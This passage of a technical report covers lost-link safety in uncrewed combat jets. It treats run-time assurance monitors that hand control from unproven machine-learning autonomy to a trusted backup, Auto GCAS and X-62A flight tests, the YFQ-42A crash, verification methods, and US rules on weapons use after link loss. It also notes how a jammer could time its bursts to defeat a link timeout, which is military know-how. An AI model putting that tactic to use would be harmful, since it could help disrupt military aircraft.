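The false-navigation row is the most worrying, because jamming and spoofing together make the aircraft need its contingency plan more often and make that plan more likely to fail. A calculation that raised only the number of link losses would leave out the second effect.

An approval based on peacetime link reliability can therefore make weak contingency software look acceptable. In 500 peacetime hours, the aircraft would lose its link about 50 times. Even if its contingency plan failed once in 100 attempts, ten times the assumed rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be roughly 60%.

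A fleet-wide average can also hide the problem. If 5% of flight hours involve jamming, the average rises only to about 0.2 link losses an hour, and the hazard rate to about 0.0002. Yet about half of all link losses would happen during those hours. An authority that looked only at the average would underestimate the hazard rate during jamming by a factor of ten.

One remedy is to set a separate limit on the chance that the contingency plan fails once the link is lost. This limit depends less on how often an enemy interferes, although the authority must still set it for the worst navigation conditions it expects. If the link is lost twice an hour, keeping the hazard rate at 0.0001 per hour would require the plan to fail no more than once in 20,000 losses.

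Another option is to state the assumed link-loss rate in the approval and restrict flights where jamming is likely to push the rate higher. NATO's first edition provides a basis for this, because it ties certification to a stated pattern of use and allows for recertification when new missions are added. In wartime, commanders might accept the higher risk and fly anyway, but they would at least know that the peacetime figure no longer applied.

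## Overriding unproven autonomy with a simpler trusted controller

A stored lost-link plan is short enough for engineers to check state by state, but mission autonomy that includes machine learning is not, because its behaviour comes from training rather than a list of rules. Gathering enough evidence through flight tests would take too long. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, warn that conventional testing of an autonomous controller may require hundreds of billions of hours. Run-time assurance avoids much of that testing by using a monitor that replaces an unproven controller with a trusted backup before the aircraft breaks a safety limit.

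### Controller, monitor, switch and backup

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a common run time assurance design with four parts. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, flies the mission. The monitor checks the aircraft's state and the primary controller's latest command against safety limits. The switch determines which controller's command reaches the aircraft. The backup controller may only level the wings and climb, but it is simple enough for engineers to examine thoroughly.

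In an uncrewed jet, the primary controller would be the mission autonomy, and the backup would probably be part of the flight autonomy. The safety argument then doesn't depend on how the mission software works. This is a large advantage because A-GRA lets the Air Force swap one company's mission software for another's. The monitor, switch and backup could stay the same after a swap, as could much of the evidence for them. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues add that the design should increase confidence in safety, not excuse a primary controller that nobody has reason to trust.

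The design also covers only measurable limits, such as those on height, g-load or distance from a border. It can't stop the mission software from choosing a foolish tactic within those limits.

### States from which the backup can recover

A car that is two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues use this example to separate two sets of states. The constraint set, C, contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment. The recoverable set, S, which they call the safe set, contains only the states from which the backup can keep the aircraft within its limits from now on:

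S = { x : x_b(t) is in C for every t ≥ 0 }

Here x is the aircraft's current state, including position, speed and heading, and x_b(t) is its state after the backup has flown it for t seconds. The car is in C but not in S.

The switch must act while the aircraft is still inside S, because once the aircraft leaves, the backup is too late to recover it. In a simple version, the computer predicts many times a second what state the primary controller's next command would produce. If that state is inside S, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while the aircraft is still recoverable. The aircraft stays inside S as long as it starts there and the predictions are right.

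Because no computer can simulate a flight indefinitely, designers simulate the backup controller for a limited time and check that the aircraft ends in a condition they already know to be safe, such as circling well inside the permitted area. A longer simulation finds more recoverable states, but errors in the aircraft model and sensor data also have longer to grow.

### How close to a border a jet can fly

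Suppose the limit is a national border and the backup is a level turn away from it. The radius of a level turn is

R = v² ÷ (g × tan φ)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 250 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, R is about 3.7 km. A jet heading straight at the border gets that much closer to it before the turn brings it parallel.

The turn does not start instantly. One second of delay for computing and for rolling into the bank adds 250 m. The jet may also be closer to the border than its computer calculates. The earlier example of inertial navigation produced an error of about 320 m by the end of a 200 km flight home. The backup must therefore take over at

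3,680 + 250 + 320 = 4,250 m

from the calculated border. A steeper turn allows a later takeover but puts more load on the aircraft.

| Bank angle | Load in a level turn | Turn radius | Takeover distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.2 g | 11.0 km | 11.6 km |
| 45° | 1.4 g | 6.4 km | 6.9 km |
| 60° | 2.0 g | 3.7 km | 4.2 km |
| 75° | 3.9 g | 1.7 km | 2.3 km |

A 100 km/h wind blowing towards the border would push the jet roughly 700 m further during the 60-degree turn, so a careful design would add that distance as well.

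A jet that approaches at a shallow angle needs less room. If χ is the angle between its heading and the border, d its calculated distance from the border, τ the delay and e the position error, its margin is

h = d − R(1 − cos χ) − vτ sin χ − e

The state is recoverable when h is zero or more. At 30 degrees to the border, the 60-degree turn needs only about 940 m in total, so a monitor that always took over at 4.2 km would interrupt a lot of safe flying.

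### Switching or filtering

A switching design does nothing until the next command would make h negative, and then gives the backup full control. Its basic condition is

use the primary command if h(next state) ≥ 0; otherwise use the backup

A filter instead changes the primary controller's command as little as it can. It chooses the command u closest to the desired command, u_des, that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast:

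minimise |u − u_des|² subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

The constant α sets how quickly the jet may use up its margin. With α at 0.1 per second, a jet with 1,000 m of margin may lose it at up to 100 m/s, and a jet with 100 m at up to 10 m/s. A jet flying straight at the border at 250 m/s would reach the filter's limit with 2,500 m of margin left, about 6.7 km from the border. The filter would then impose a gentle turn and tighten it as the margin shrank. The switch would not act until the jet was 4.2 km away, and would then bank it to 60 degrees.

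The switch is easier to verify, because the aircraft is always under one controller or the other. But it can flick back and forth near the limit, which wears out parts and disrupts the mission. Designers can prevent this by latching the backup, so that it keeps control until the aircraft meets a separate release condition. A filter intervenes more smoothly and lets the aircraft fly along a limit for a long time, but it usually needs more computing and a more detailed mathematical model. According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, the standards body ASTM based its first standard for run-time assurance in uncrewed aircraft on switching, and a later edition also allowed for filters.

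Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use a cheaper compromise. Their system mixes the two commands:

u = (1 − λ) × primary command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

λ is close to zero far from the limit, where the primary controller flies the aircraft, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup flies it. The constant β sets how late and how sharply control shifts to the backup.

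### Ground-collision avoidance in crewed fighters

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the switching idea to human pilots. The US Air Force has flown it on F-16s since late 2014 and on F-35s since 2019. Its computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the F-16 upright and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

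In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet (about 5,200 m to 2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another jet radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS acted at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* notes that the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, so the system was not solely responsible for the recovery.

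Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because its count ended earlier, and says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground. These are the developers' own figures, and a count of saves leaves out failures and needless activations. The saves are still good evidence, since an unconscious pilot in a fast dive would almost certainly have crashed.

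The designers' aims were, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering, and to prevent collisions. They worried that pilots would switch off a system that annoyed them. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The designers concluded that a takeover would not be a nuisance if it came with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

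The Auto GCAS record supports run-time assurance for a narrow task in which the terrain is fixed, the recovery lasts seconds, and a pilot is normally there to fly the aircraft afterwards.

### Flight tests of learned controllers

Most of the relevant flight testing has used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to fly under experimental control software. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the state of the art because an AI agent can fly it in live air-to-air engagements. Its recent flights supported Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The paper also notes that testing with the aircraft does not include real-world sensors, electronic interference, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air combat.

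The X-62A also has a monitor. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues explain that if an experimental controller exceeds preset limits on quantities such as speed, bank angle or g-load, the aircraft's simulation system disconnects it and a safety pilot takes over. Learned controllers have therefore flown on a jet with run-time protection, though with a human pilot as the backup.

Singletary and colleagues tested an automatic backup system on the X-62A in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the system supervised a human pilot who deliberately tried to break its limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a load of 0.2 to 4 g and a virtual border. Its backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. In one test, the pilot kept trying to roll towards the border for about 25 seconds, and the system held the jet parallel to the border.

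The system kept the aircraft within its height limits and on the right side of the border. The g-load briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft responded in more complicated ways than the model. The jet also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the height limits. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by giving the backup more control, but they chose to leave the pilot some authority. An uncrewed jet has no pilot aboard, so its designers could give the backup more control.

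*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a safety filter over a neural network controller trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and tested it in a simulation using a model of the X-62A. None of these works reports a flight in which an automatic backup supervised a learned controller on a full-size jet with no human ready to step in.

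### What changes when the link fails

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation. Their plan has three monitors: an automatic one for collisions and borders, another for the aircraft's flight limits, and a safety pilot on board as the "last line of safety". The flights would be in daylight and good weather, with no adversary. If anything unforeseen happened, the human pilots would take over.

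A remote controller is the nearest thing an uncrewed jet has to that safety pilot, but can't intervene once the link fails. If the automatic monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000, and an attentive controller would catch nine out of ten of those, losing the link raises the share that get through from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The increase would be smaller for sudden dangers, because a remote controller could rarely react in time. The controller is more useful against slow errors, such as a route drifting towards the wrong country.

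The backup may also have to do more than handle a brief emergency. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues distinguish a recovery controller, which deals with an emergency and hands control back, from a reversionary controller, which takes over the rest of the task. Auto GCAS is a recovery controller. After a lost link, a jet may need a reversionary one that can navigate, avoid other aircraft, manage fuel and land. The 900 km flight home in the fuel example takes about 67 minutes, some 400 times as long as a ten-second recovery, so there is more time for something to fail.

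Fuel also affects which states are recoverable. Fixed-wing designs often assume the aircraft can circle in safe airspace forever, but a jet can circle only until it runs out of fuel, so its simulated recovery has to end on a runway or at a planned crash site. If the mission software would take the jet past the last point where it can safely turn back, the monitor should intervene just as it would at a border, even though the jet could fly for another half hour before anything went wrong.

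The two controllers also need a rule for handing control back. Auto GCAS can return it within seconds because a pilot is there to judge what happened. If the backup on an uncrewed jet has just stopped the mission software from flying across a border, and nobody can find out what went wrong, giving that software control again is risky. One cautious rule would be that, while the link is down, the backup keeps control after any takeover and flies the lost-link plan.

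Designers can avoid some of these problems by disconnecting the mission software as soon as the jet starts its flight home. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller can do the job, since the extra parts add cost, complexity and ways to fail. Flying a stored route home is fairly simple. Run-time assurance becomes more valuable if the jet must rejoin its formation or continue its task without a link, because the unproven software then keeps flying the jet.

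### Bad data, needless takeovers and close formations

Even if the backup works exactly as designed, the monitor can only be as accurate as its data. Suppose false satellite signals make a jet's calculated position 5 km further from the border than its true one. The monitor would start the 60-degree turn at a calculated distance of 4.2 km, when the jet was already about 750 m across the border. The turn would then carry it almost 4 km further in.

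Bad data can also make the recovery dangerous. An Auto GCAS with a faulty attitude reading could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers guard against this by checking for missing or unreasonable data and by keeping the system from acting if a supporting subsystem has failed. Not acting is sensible with a pilot on board, but in an uncrewed jet without a link it would leave the unproven controller flying with no protection. The jet needs a cruder fallback, such as levelling the wings and climbing gently, using independent sensors.

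False alarms are a different problem. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. An uncrewed jet has no pilot aboard to do that, but needless takeovers could still ruin a mission, and an enemy might cause them on purpose. If an enemy shifted the jet's calculated position 5 km towards a border, the controller would trigger the turn while the jet was still 9.2 km away. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring navigation sources to agree before a takeover, but the jet could get closer to the border while the controller waited.

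A backup controller that is safe for an aircraft flying alone may be unsafe when another is nearby. If two jets are flying side by side at 250 m/s, 200 m apart and at the same height, and one starts a turn towards the other at 60 degrees of bank, it crosses the other's path about five seconds later, 22 m behind it. That is closer than the 30 m minimum in an example from Hobbs, Mote and colleagues. The turn also takes the jet through the other's exhaust and wake, which Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues list as a possible cause of losing control.

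The monitor can avoid this by choosing among several manoeuvres, provided it has the other jet's position. One automatic system for avoiding collisions between fighters considers nine manoeuvres. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* describes a version that guards against collisions with the ground and with other aircraft. This version was ready to move into service but lacked a suitable data link for the aircraft to share their positions. Jamming strong enough to cut a jet's command link might also cut that kind of link, in which case the monitor would need its own sensors to find nearby aircraft.

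Limits can also conflict. If a jet is about to hit a hill and cross a border, a monitor that handles one danger at a time may steer the jet over the hill and across the border. An integrated monitor can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to build and is harder to verify.

### The YFQ-42A crash

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off near an airport owned by General Atomics in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software after a joint review with the Air Force, and flights resumed by 21 May. Neither the company nor the Air Force has described the accident as involving a lost control link.

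The fault matters here because it was in the autopilot, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* notes is part of the flight autonomy. A run-time assurance design would normally trust that layer to rescue the aircraft from its mission software.

That layer was new and complex. In Trimble's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, David Alexander, who runs General Atomics' aircraft business, said its standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties on drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The new one, designed for sharp turns and high g-loads, had flown only about 43. Even if all 43 flights had been accident-free, they would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the autopilot's crash rate was below about one in 15 flights.

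The new autopilot also limits commands to avoid overstressing the aircraft, and it has to adjust those limits with speed. Alexander called this part "really complicated". A backup that uses the same autopilot has the same complexity, even if its own instructions are simple.

An error in the calculated weight can affect the monitor and the backup at the same time. Suppose a jet is 10% heavier than its computer calculated, and the autopilot produces only the lift it planned for a turn at 60 degrees of bank. The jet can then sustain about 1.8 g instead of 2 g, and its level turn widens from 3.7 km to 4.2 km. The extra 520 m uses up nearly all of the 570 m allowed for delay and position error in the border example. If the monitor predicts the turn using the same wrong weight, it gives no warning.

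General Atomics has not said whether a separate monitor was running on the aircraft that crashed. A monitor might not have helped, because a jet just after take-off has little height or speed to spare, so any backup could recover it from only a few states. A check before the jet leaves the ground would have more time to work. For the same thrust, a jet that is 10% heavier than expected accelerates about 9% more slowly, so a computer could compare the measured acceleration along the runway with the predicted one and stop the take-off. That would catch a wrong weight but not a wrong centre of gravity, which ground crews would have to check by weighing the aircraft at each wheel.

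## How contingency behaviour is tested and proved

Engineers check contingency behaviour in several ways because each can miss some kinds of fault. A simulation that used the same wrong weight as the YFQ-42A's autopilot, for example, would probably not have revealed the fault that brought the aircraft down. Engineers usually start with a model of the logic and end with flights under jamming.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
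|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Bad sequences of events, even very rare ones | Coding errors, and anything the model leaves out |
| Simulation | Plans that run short of fuel or end in the wrong place | Errors in the simulated aircraft, radio or weather |
| Real flight computer in a simulated flight | Late calculations and faulty connections between computers | Blocked antennas, vibration and real radio noise |
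| Link cuts in flight | Wrong responses by the complete aircraft | Rare combinations, and the effects of jamming |
| Jamming on a range | Receivers that fail in noise or recover badly | Tactics that the range's own jammers don't use |

### Checking every order of events

A model checker is a program that works through every state a model can reach and looks for any that break a rule. If it finds one, it lists the steps that lead there.

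Suppose a jet has lost its link and is circling near its base, ready to land when its hold timer ends. In this illustrative design, the pilot can take control back only during the hold. The computer first approves the pilot's request, then completes the handover a tenth of a second later. The model has three variables:

- link: down or up
- handover: none, approved or complete
- plan: hold or land

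Four events can change them:

- The link returns.
- The computer approves a handover, if the link is up and the jet is still in the hold.
- The computer completes an approved handover, if the link is up.
- The landing starts, if the jet is in the hold and the handover is not complete.

The landing routine and the pilot must never control the aircraft at the same time. In the notation used earlier, with ∧ for "and", the rule is

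□ ¬( land ∧ complete )

The variables allow 12 combinations, of which the jet can reach eight. From a start with the link down, the events can happen in only four orders:

| Order of events | Who controls the jet at the end |
|---|---|
| Landing starts, link returns | Landing routine |
| Link returns, landing starts | Landing routine |
| Link returns, computer approves handover, handover completes | Pilot |
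| Link returns, computer approves handover, landing starts, handover completes | Both |

In the bottom row, the pilot may command a climb while the landing routine commands a descent. Each check in the design looks sensible by itself. The computer approves the handover because the landing hasn't started, and starts the landing because the handover isn't complete.

Flight tests would probably miss this fault. If the pilot's request comes at a random moment in a 20-minute hold, the chance that the timer ends during that tenth of a second is about one in 12,000. The risk in service could be higher, because a pilot who sees the jet is about to land has a reason to take over at the last moment.

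One fix is to forbid the landing once the computer has approved a handover. The jet can then reach only six states, none with a conflict. But in this model, the link always stays up after it returns. If the link drops again between approval and completion, the handover can't finish and the new rule blocks the landing, so the jet circles until it runs out of fuel. The checker can find this only if engineers add a second link failure to the model, along with a requirement that the jet eventually land or return to the pilot's control.

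Models also grow quickly. Seven plan states, three fuel levels and yes-or-no variables for the link, navigation and engine give 168 combinations. Adding a timer that counts 1,200 seconds raises the total to about 200,000, and adding a second jet with the same logic raises it to about 41 billion. Engineers can shrink the model by recording only whether the timer is running or has ended, but that may hide timing errors.

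In *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020) warn that formal verification usually applies to a model rather than the software itself, so a proved property may not hold if the model is inaccurate. They also considered it impractical at the time to verify an entire system as complex as ICAROUS, NASA's software for flying uncrewed aircraft without constant human supervision.

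### From simulation to real jamming

Simulation tests the logic together with the aircraft's physical flight. Each run can use a different wind, fuel load, position and moment of link loss. The results depend on how well the simulated aircraft matches the real one. A mismatch of this kind caused the brief excess g-load in the X-62A tests.

Engineers can next use hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the real flight computer to simulated sensors and radios. This runs the actual software at its actual speed. It might show that a busy computer takes 1.2 seconds to start a plan that must start within one second.

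In flight, the test team can cut the link by switching off a transmitter. The team should cut the uplink alone, the downlink alone and both together, then restore the link at different points in the plan. Three kinds of loss and the six states of the earlier lost-link plan give 18 combinations. The ten flight trials in the earlier example certification basis are too few to cover each combination once.

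Switching off a transmitter stops all messages, while jamming often lets some through late or damaged. Jamming on a range therefore tests the real antennas and receivers in a way that switching off the transmitter does not. But the range must avoid disrupting other radio users, and a jet at 10,000 m has a line of sight to transmitters hundreds of kilometres away. The team may have to limit the jammer's power, frequencies and hours. It may also avoid using the jet's best defences against jamming where others could record them.

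### Monitors built from requirements

Most of these tests end before an aircraft enters service, but an onboard monitor can keep checking the requirements on every flight. A monitor alone only detects a violation, so run-time assurance adds a backup controller to respond to it.

NASA's Monitoring ICAROUS project aims to generate these monitors directly from written requirements. An engineer writes a rule in restricted English, and a tool called FRET translates it into timed logic. A second tool, Copilot, helps turn that logic into C code that runs on the aircraft. Dutle and colleagues' example requires an aircraft in flight to stay at least 250 feet (76 m) horizontally or 50 feet (15 m) vertically from any other. A lost-link rule in the same style might read: "In flight, when no valid message has arrived for 16 seconds, the aircraft shall within 1 second satisfy contingency state."

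In the planned system, the monitor would alert the operator to a violation, and the operator would then return the aircraft to a safe state. A combat jet that has lost its link cannot alert its operator, so its monitor would have to trigger an onboard response instead. The project was unfinished in 2020, and Dutle and colleagues report no flights with the complete system.

A German project got as far as testing monitors on a real flight computer. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2018) describes about a year's work by Saarland University and the German Aerospace Center on the ARTIS family of research aircraft. The newest was superARTIS, a two-rotor aircraft weighing up to 85 kg. One monitor checked how regularly data arrived. It also compared each change in GPS position with the distance the aircraft should have covered at its measured speed, and raised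 an alarm if the GPS distance exceeded that by more than 1 m. Another monitor tracked the mission software's state machine to detect invalid transitions and landings that took more than 20 seconds.

The GPS check could catch a sudden jump but not a slow drift. Data reached the monitor 50 times a second, so a false drift of 40 m/s would add only 0.8 m between readings and raise no alarm. After five minutes the position would be wrong by 12 km.

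Adolf and colleagues first ran the monitors on stored logs of simulated flights, processing flights of up to 15 minutes within seconds. They then ran the monitors on a flight computer in simulation. The navigation, control and mission programs kept running at their normal 50 cycles a second, and the aircraft flew the same simulated routes as before. This is good evidence that the monitors did not overload the computer. The team did not run the monitors during real flights, and they measured speed and memory use but did not measure the share of faults caught.

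Even if a requirement is well written, a monitor with a bug could check it incorrectly. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks the C code Copilot generates. For each monitor, the tool tries to prove that the specification and the code start in matching states and that every step keeps them matching. If both proofs succeed, the code raises the same alarms as the specification for any sequence of inputs, however long.

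Tests on Copilot's own examples exposed memory errors, wrong code and calculations that did not match. In one case, the C code gave the sign of zero as 1, while Copilot's definition gave 0. A monitor that used this function on an aircraft's climb rate would have treated level flight as a climb. The developers have fixed all these bugs.

The tool also verified a monitor that warns when an uncrewed aircraft gets too close to another, completing the main proof in less than a second. Other verified monitors flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal, before they happened. To support the case for flying them, the team combined the proofs with randomised tests for crashes and measurements of time and memory use. The paper doesn't report the number of flights or warnings. A similar monitor could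 check the changes of state in a lost-link plan.

Scott and colleagues still have to trust the compiler and their tools' models of the two languages. The proof covers code compiled with little optimisation, although the aircraft may carry a more optimised version. It shows that the code does the same decimal arithmetic as the specification in the same order, but not that rounding errors are harmless or that the requirement is right. If somebody typed 160 seconds instead of 16 in the requirement, the tool would still prove that the monitor waits 160 seconds as specified.

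### Helicopter landings that met the specification

Proof works well for timers and boundaries but less well for decisions that depend on judgement. In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu examined whether flight data could justify letting software choose where to land. Their University of Maryland study used a UH-1 helicopter that Aurora Flight Sciences had fitted with a laser scanner and landing software. A test pilot stayed on board to take over if necessary. They treated 21 flights between December 2017 and May 2018 as if they were the two usual stages of military flight testing.

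The first six flights took place at Quantico, Virginia, under scripted conditions. The test team set out obstacles and drove a golf cart into the landing zone to see whether the helicopter would break off its approach, which it did. The helicopter made 33 autonomous landings with no safety problems. Costello and colleagues had set the pass mark at 25.

The other 15 flights took place at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the Californian desert, and ten of them supported a field exercise. The helicopter made 46 autonomous landings by the study's count, although the figures for individual flights add up to 47. It landed in dust thick enough to hide the ground from the pilot.

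The software also treated anything 11 inches (28 cm) high as an obstacle, so it rejected sites where the pilot could have landed among small shrubs and tumbleweeds. When Marines marked a landing spot with sandbags, the software avoided them, and the pilot had to take over. Senior naval officers who qualify helicopter pilots agreed unanimously that the system was not ready to make a qualified pilot's decisions. Costello and colleagues concluded that the Navy would not clear it for this mission, although none of its decisions would have been unsafe.

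The study did not test an actual application for clearance. The system was a technology demonstrator with wide safety margins, the same pilot flew every time, and the assessment of the desert flights was partly subjective. Still, the software met its written requirements and then encountered situations that those requirements did not cover. Costello and colleagues suggest approving such software on the basis of what it will not do. It could decide freely within set limits, and the aircraft would return to known behaviour if it reached one, much as in run-time assurance.

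A simple lost-link plan avoids most of this difficulty because it requires little judgement. After losing its link, the Navy's MQ-8 helicopter flies to a stored point and lands without assessing the ground there. Testers can easily check this behaviour, but the helicopter could land on a truck parked there. A jet diverting without a link would have the same problem with a blocked runway.

### How many trials are enough

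Even 79 landings without a safety problem reveal little about rare failures. If a behaviour fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a team needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05. For 79 trials, the formula gives a limit of about 3.8%, or one failure in 26 landings.

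The table assumes that a test team can fit five independent link losses into each flight and make two flights a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Flights | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 60 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 600 | 10 months |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 12,000 | 16 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 60,000 | 82 years |

One in 20,000 is the rate that the lost-link plan needed in the earlier jamming example. Flight testing alone clearly can't show it.

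A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7/p, or 4,700 when p is one in a thousand. If the team then changes the software to fix the fault, its earlier trials tested a different program, so strictly the team should start counting again.

The trials also have to be independent. Software normally does the same thing each time it receives identical inputs, so 3,000 identical runs count as one trial. Cutting the link at the same waypoint on 3,000 calm days would be only slightly better.

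### What simulated trials can't settle

A simulator makes large numbers of trials affordable. If a 90-minute flight takes nine minutes to simulate, 500 computers can finish 300,000 flights in less than four days. But this measures the failure rate of the simulated aircraft. For the real one, a cautious limit is

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which the simulator gets the outcome wrong

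Suppose all 300,000 simulated trials succeed, which puts the simulated failure rate below one in 100,000. The team then repeats 100 of the cases in real flight, and the simulator predicts every outcome correctly. By the 3/p rule, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 3% of cases, so the limit on the real failure rate is also about 3%, and further simulation would hardly reduce it. The true rate may be much lower, because many simulator errors would not hide a failure. Engineers can also check parts of the simulation separately, such as the antenna model.

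These calculations also assume that the trials resemble the link losses the aircraft will meet in service. An enemy can choose conditions the trials did not cover. If the link timeout is 16 seconds, a jammer could transmit for 15 seconds, let one heartbeat through and start again. Each heartbeat would restart the timer, so the aircraft would never declare the link lost, even though its controller could hardly reach it.

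Thousands of trials with random jamming might never produce this pattern, but an enemy who had worked out the timeout could produce it every time. Designers could fix this by also measuring the share of messages lost over a minute. The enemy would then look for another weakness, so a test team needs people who do the same, although the list of weaknesses they produce does not give a failure rate.

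The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US directive on weapons with autonomous functions, requires realistic testing against "adaptive adversaries". It does not set a number of trials or require particular jamming tests.

### Testing again after an update

Section 3 of the directive also covers changes to a system after its initial operational testing. Testers must check that a change has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also identify any new operating states. The Pentagon's head of operational testing can then require extra tests of each new or revised state. If the change affects the state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move between states, the whole system "may" need further operational testing.

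The fix in the model-checking example adds no states, but it changes when the aircraft can move from holding to landing, so it could count as a change to the matrix. Adding a "rejoin formation" state to the six-state plan would be a bigger change, with up to 12 new transitions to check.

A simple list of states and transitions would not show some important changes. Lengthening the hold from 20 to 30 minutes does not change the list, but in the earlier fuel example it moves the last safe turning point 67 km closer to base. Testers should therefore repeat the fuel checks as well. The directive's broader rule on safety features could cover this if someone has identified the fuel margin as critical.

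Engineers can repeat model checks and saved simulations overnight after every update, but they cannot repeat months of flight tests each time. If the flight autonomy handles every lost link by itself, a change of mission software should need little new flying beyond tests of the points where the two programs exchange control. Testers have much more to repeat if the mission software keeps flying the jet after the link fails.

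### Emerald Flag

In December 2026 the Air Force sent its new uncrewed jets to Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. On 3 December, Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that the aircraft had left Creech Air Force Base. Flight trackers showed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s landing at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida.

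Emerald Flag usually focuses on networks and command and control, so it would be a natural place to test lost links. The Air Force has not disclosed whether it plans to cut or jam links there. It will not discuss its test plans beforehand and promises only "limited details" afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

The journey may be more informative about lost-link planning than the announcements. The aircraft flew about 1,785 miles (2,900 km) across the United States. Trevithick and Altman infer that the Air Force needed special clearances and sent crewed chase aircraft. Those clearances presumably covered what the jets would do if they lost their links, but the plans are not public.

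Cutting the jets' control links at the exercise would be useful, but it could not establish a low failure rate. If each of the four jets made five flights with three independent cuts per flight, there would be 60 trials. Even with no failures, those trials would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 20.

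## What the aircraft may do with its weapons after link loss

A jet that has lost its link can fly home exactly as tested with live missiles still on board. Whether it may fire them is a question of weapons policy, not airworthiness. For US forces, the main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023. The rewrite dropped the 2012 version's rule for lost communications.

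### The 2012 rule

The Department of Defense's 2012 text covered semi-autonomous weapon systems on uncrewed platforms. Designers had to ensure that such a system would not select and engage new targets by itself when communications were degraded or lost. It could engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an authorised human operator had already selected. In the notation used earlier, the rule is

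□( (k ∧ f) → s )

where k means that communications are degraded or lost, f means that the system attacks a target, and s means that an authorised operator had already selected that target.

The rule applied as soon as communications were degraded, so it did not depend on the link timeout. With a 16-second timeout, it would have covered the 4 km that a jet flies before declaring its link lost. A team could easily test the rule by cutting the link in a simulation, presenting an unselected target and seeing whether the jet attacked. But the rule did not limit how old the operator's target selection could be, so one made an hour earlier still counted.

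The sentence may not have been an absolute ban. It appeared in a list of weapons that could go through the ordinary approval process, and anything outside that list needed approval from three senior officials. Those officials may have been able to approve a jet that chose its own targets after losing its link, unless the word "must" in the sentence ruled out exceptions.

### What the 2023 text still requires

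| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or lost communications | No attack on targets an operator had not already selected | No specific rule |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Meaning of "specific target group" | No definition | A particular formation or flight, but not a type of tank or aircraft |
| Autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles with lethal force | Senior review | No senior review if an operator supervises them and the targets are equipment |
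| Waiver of senior review | Excludes the legal review | Includes the legal review, though a separate duty to hold one remains |

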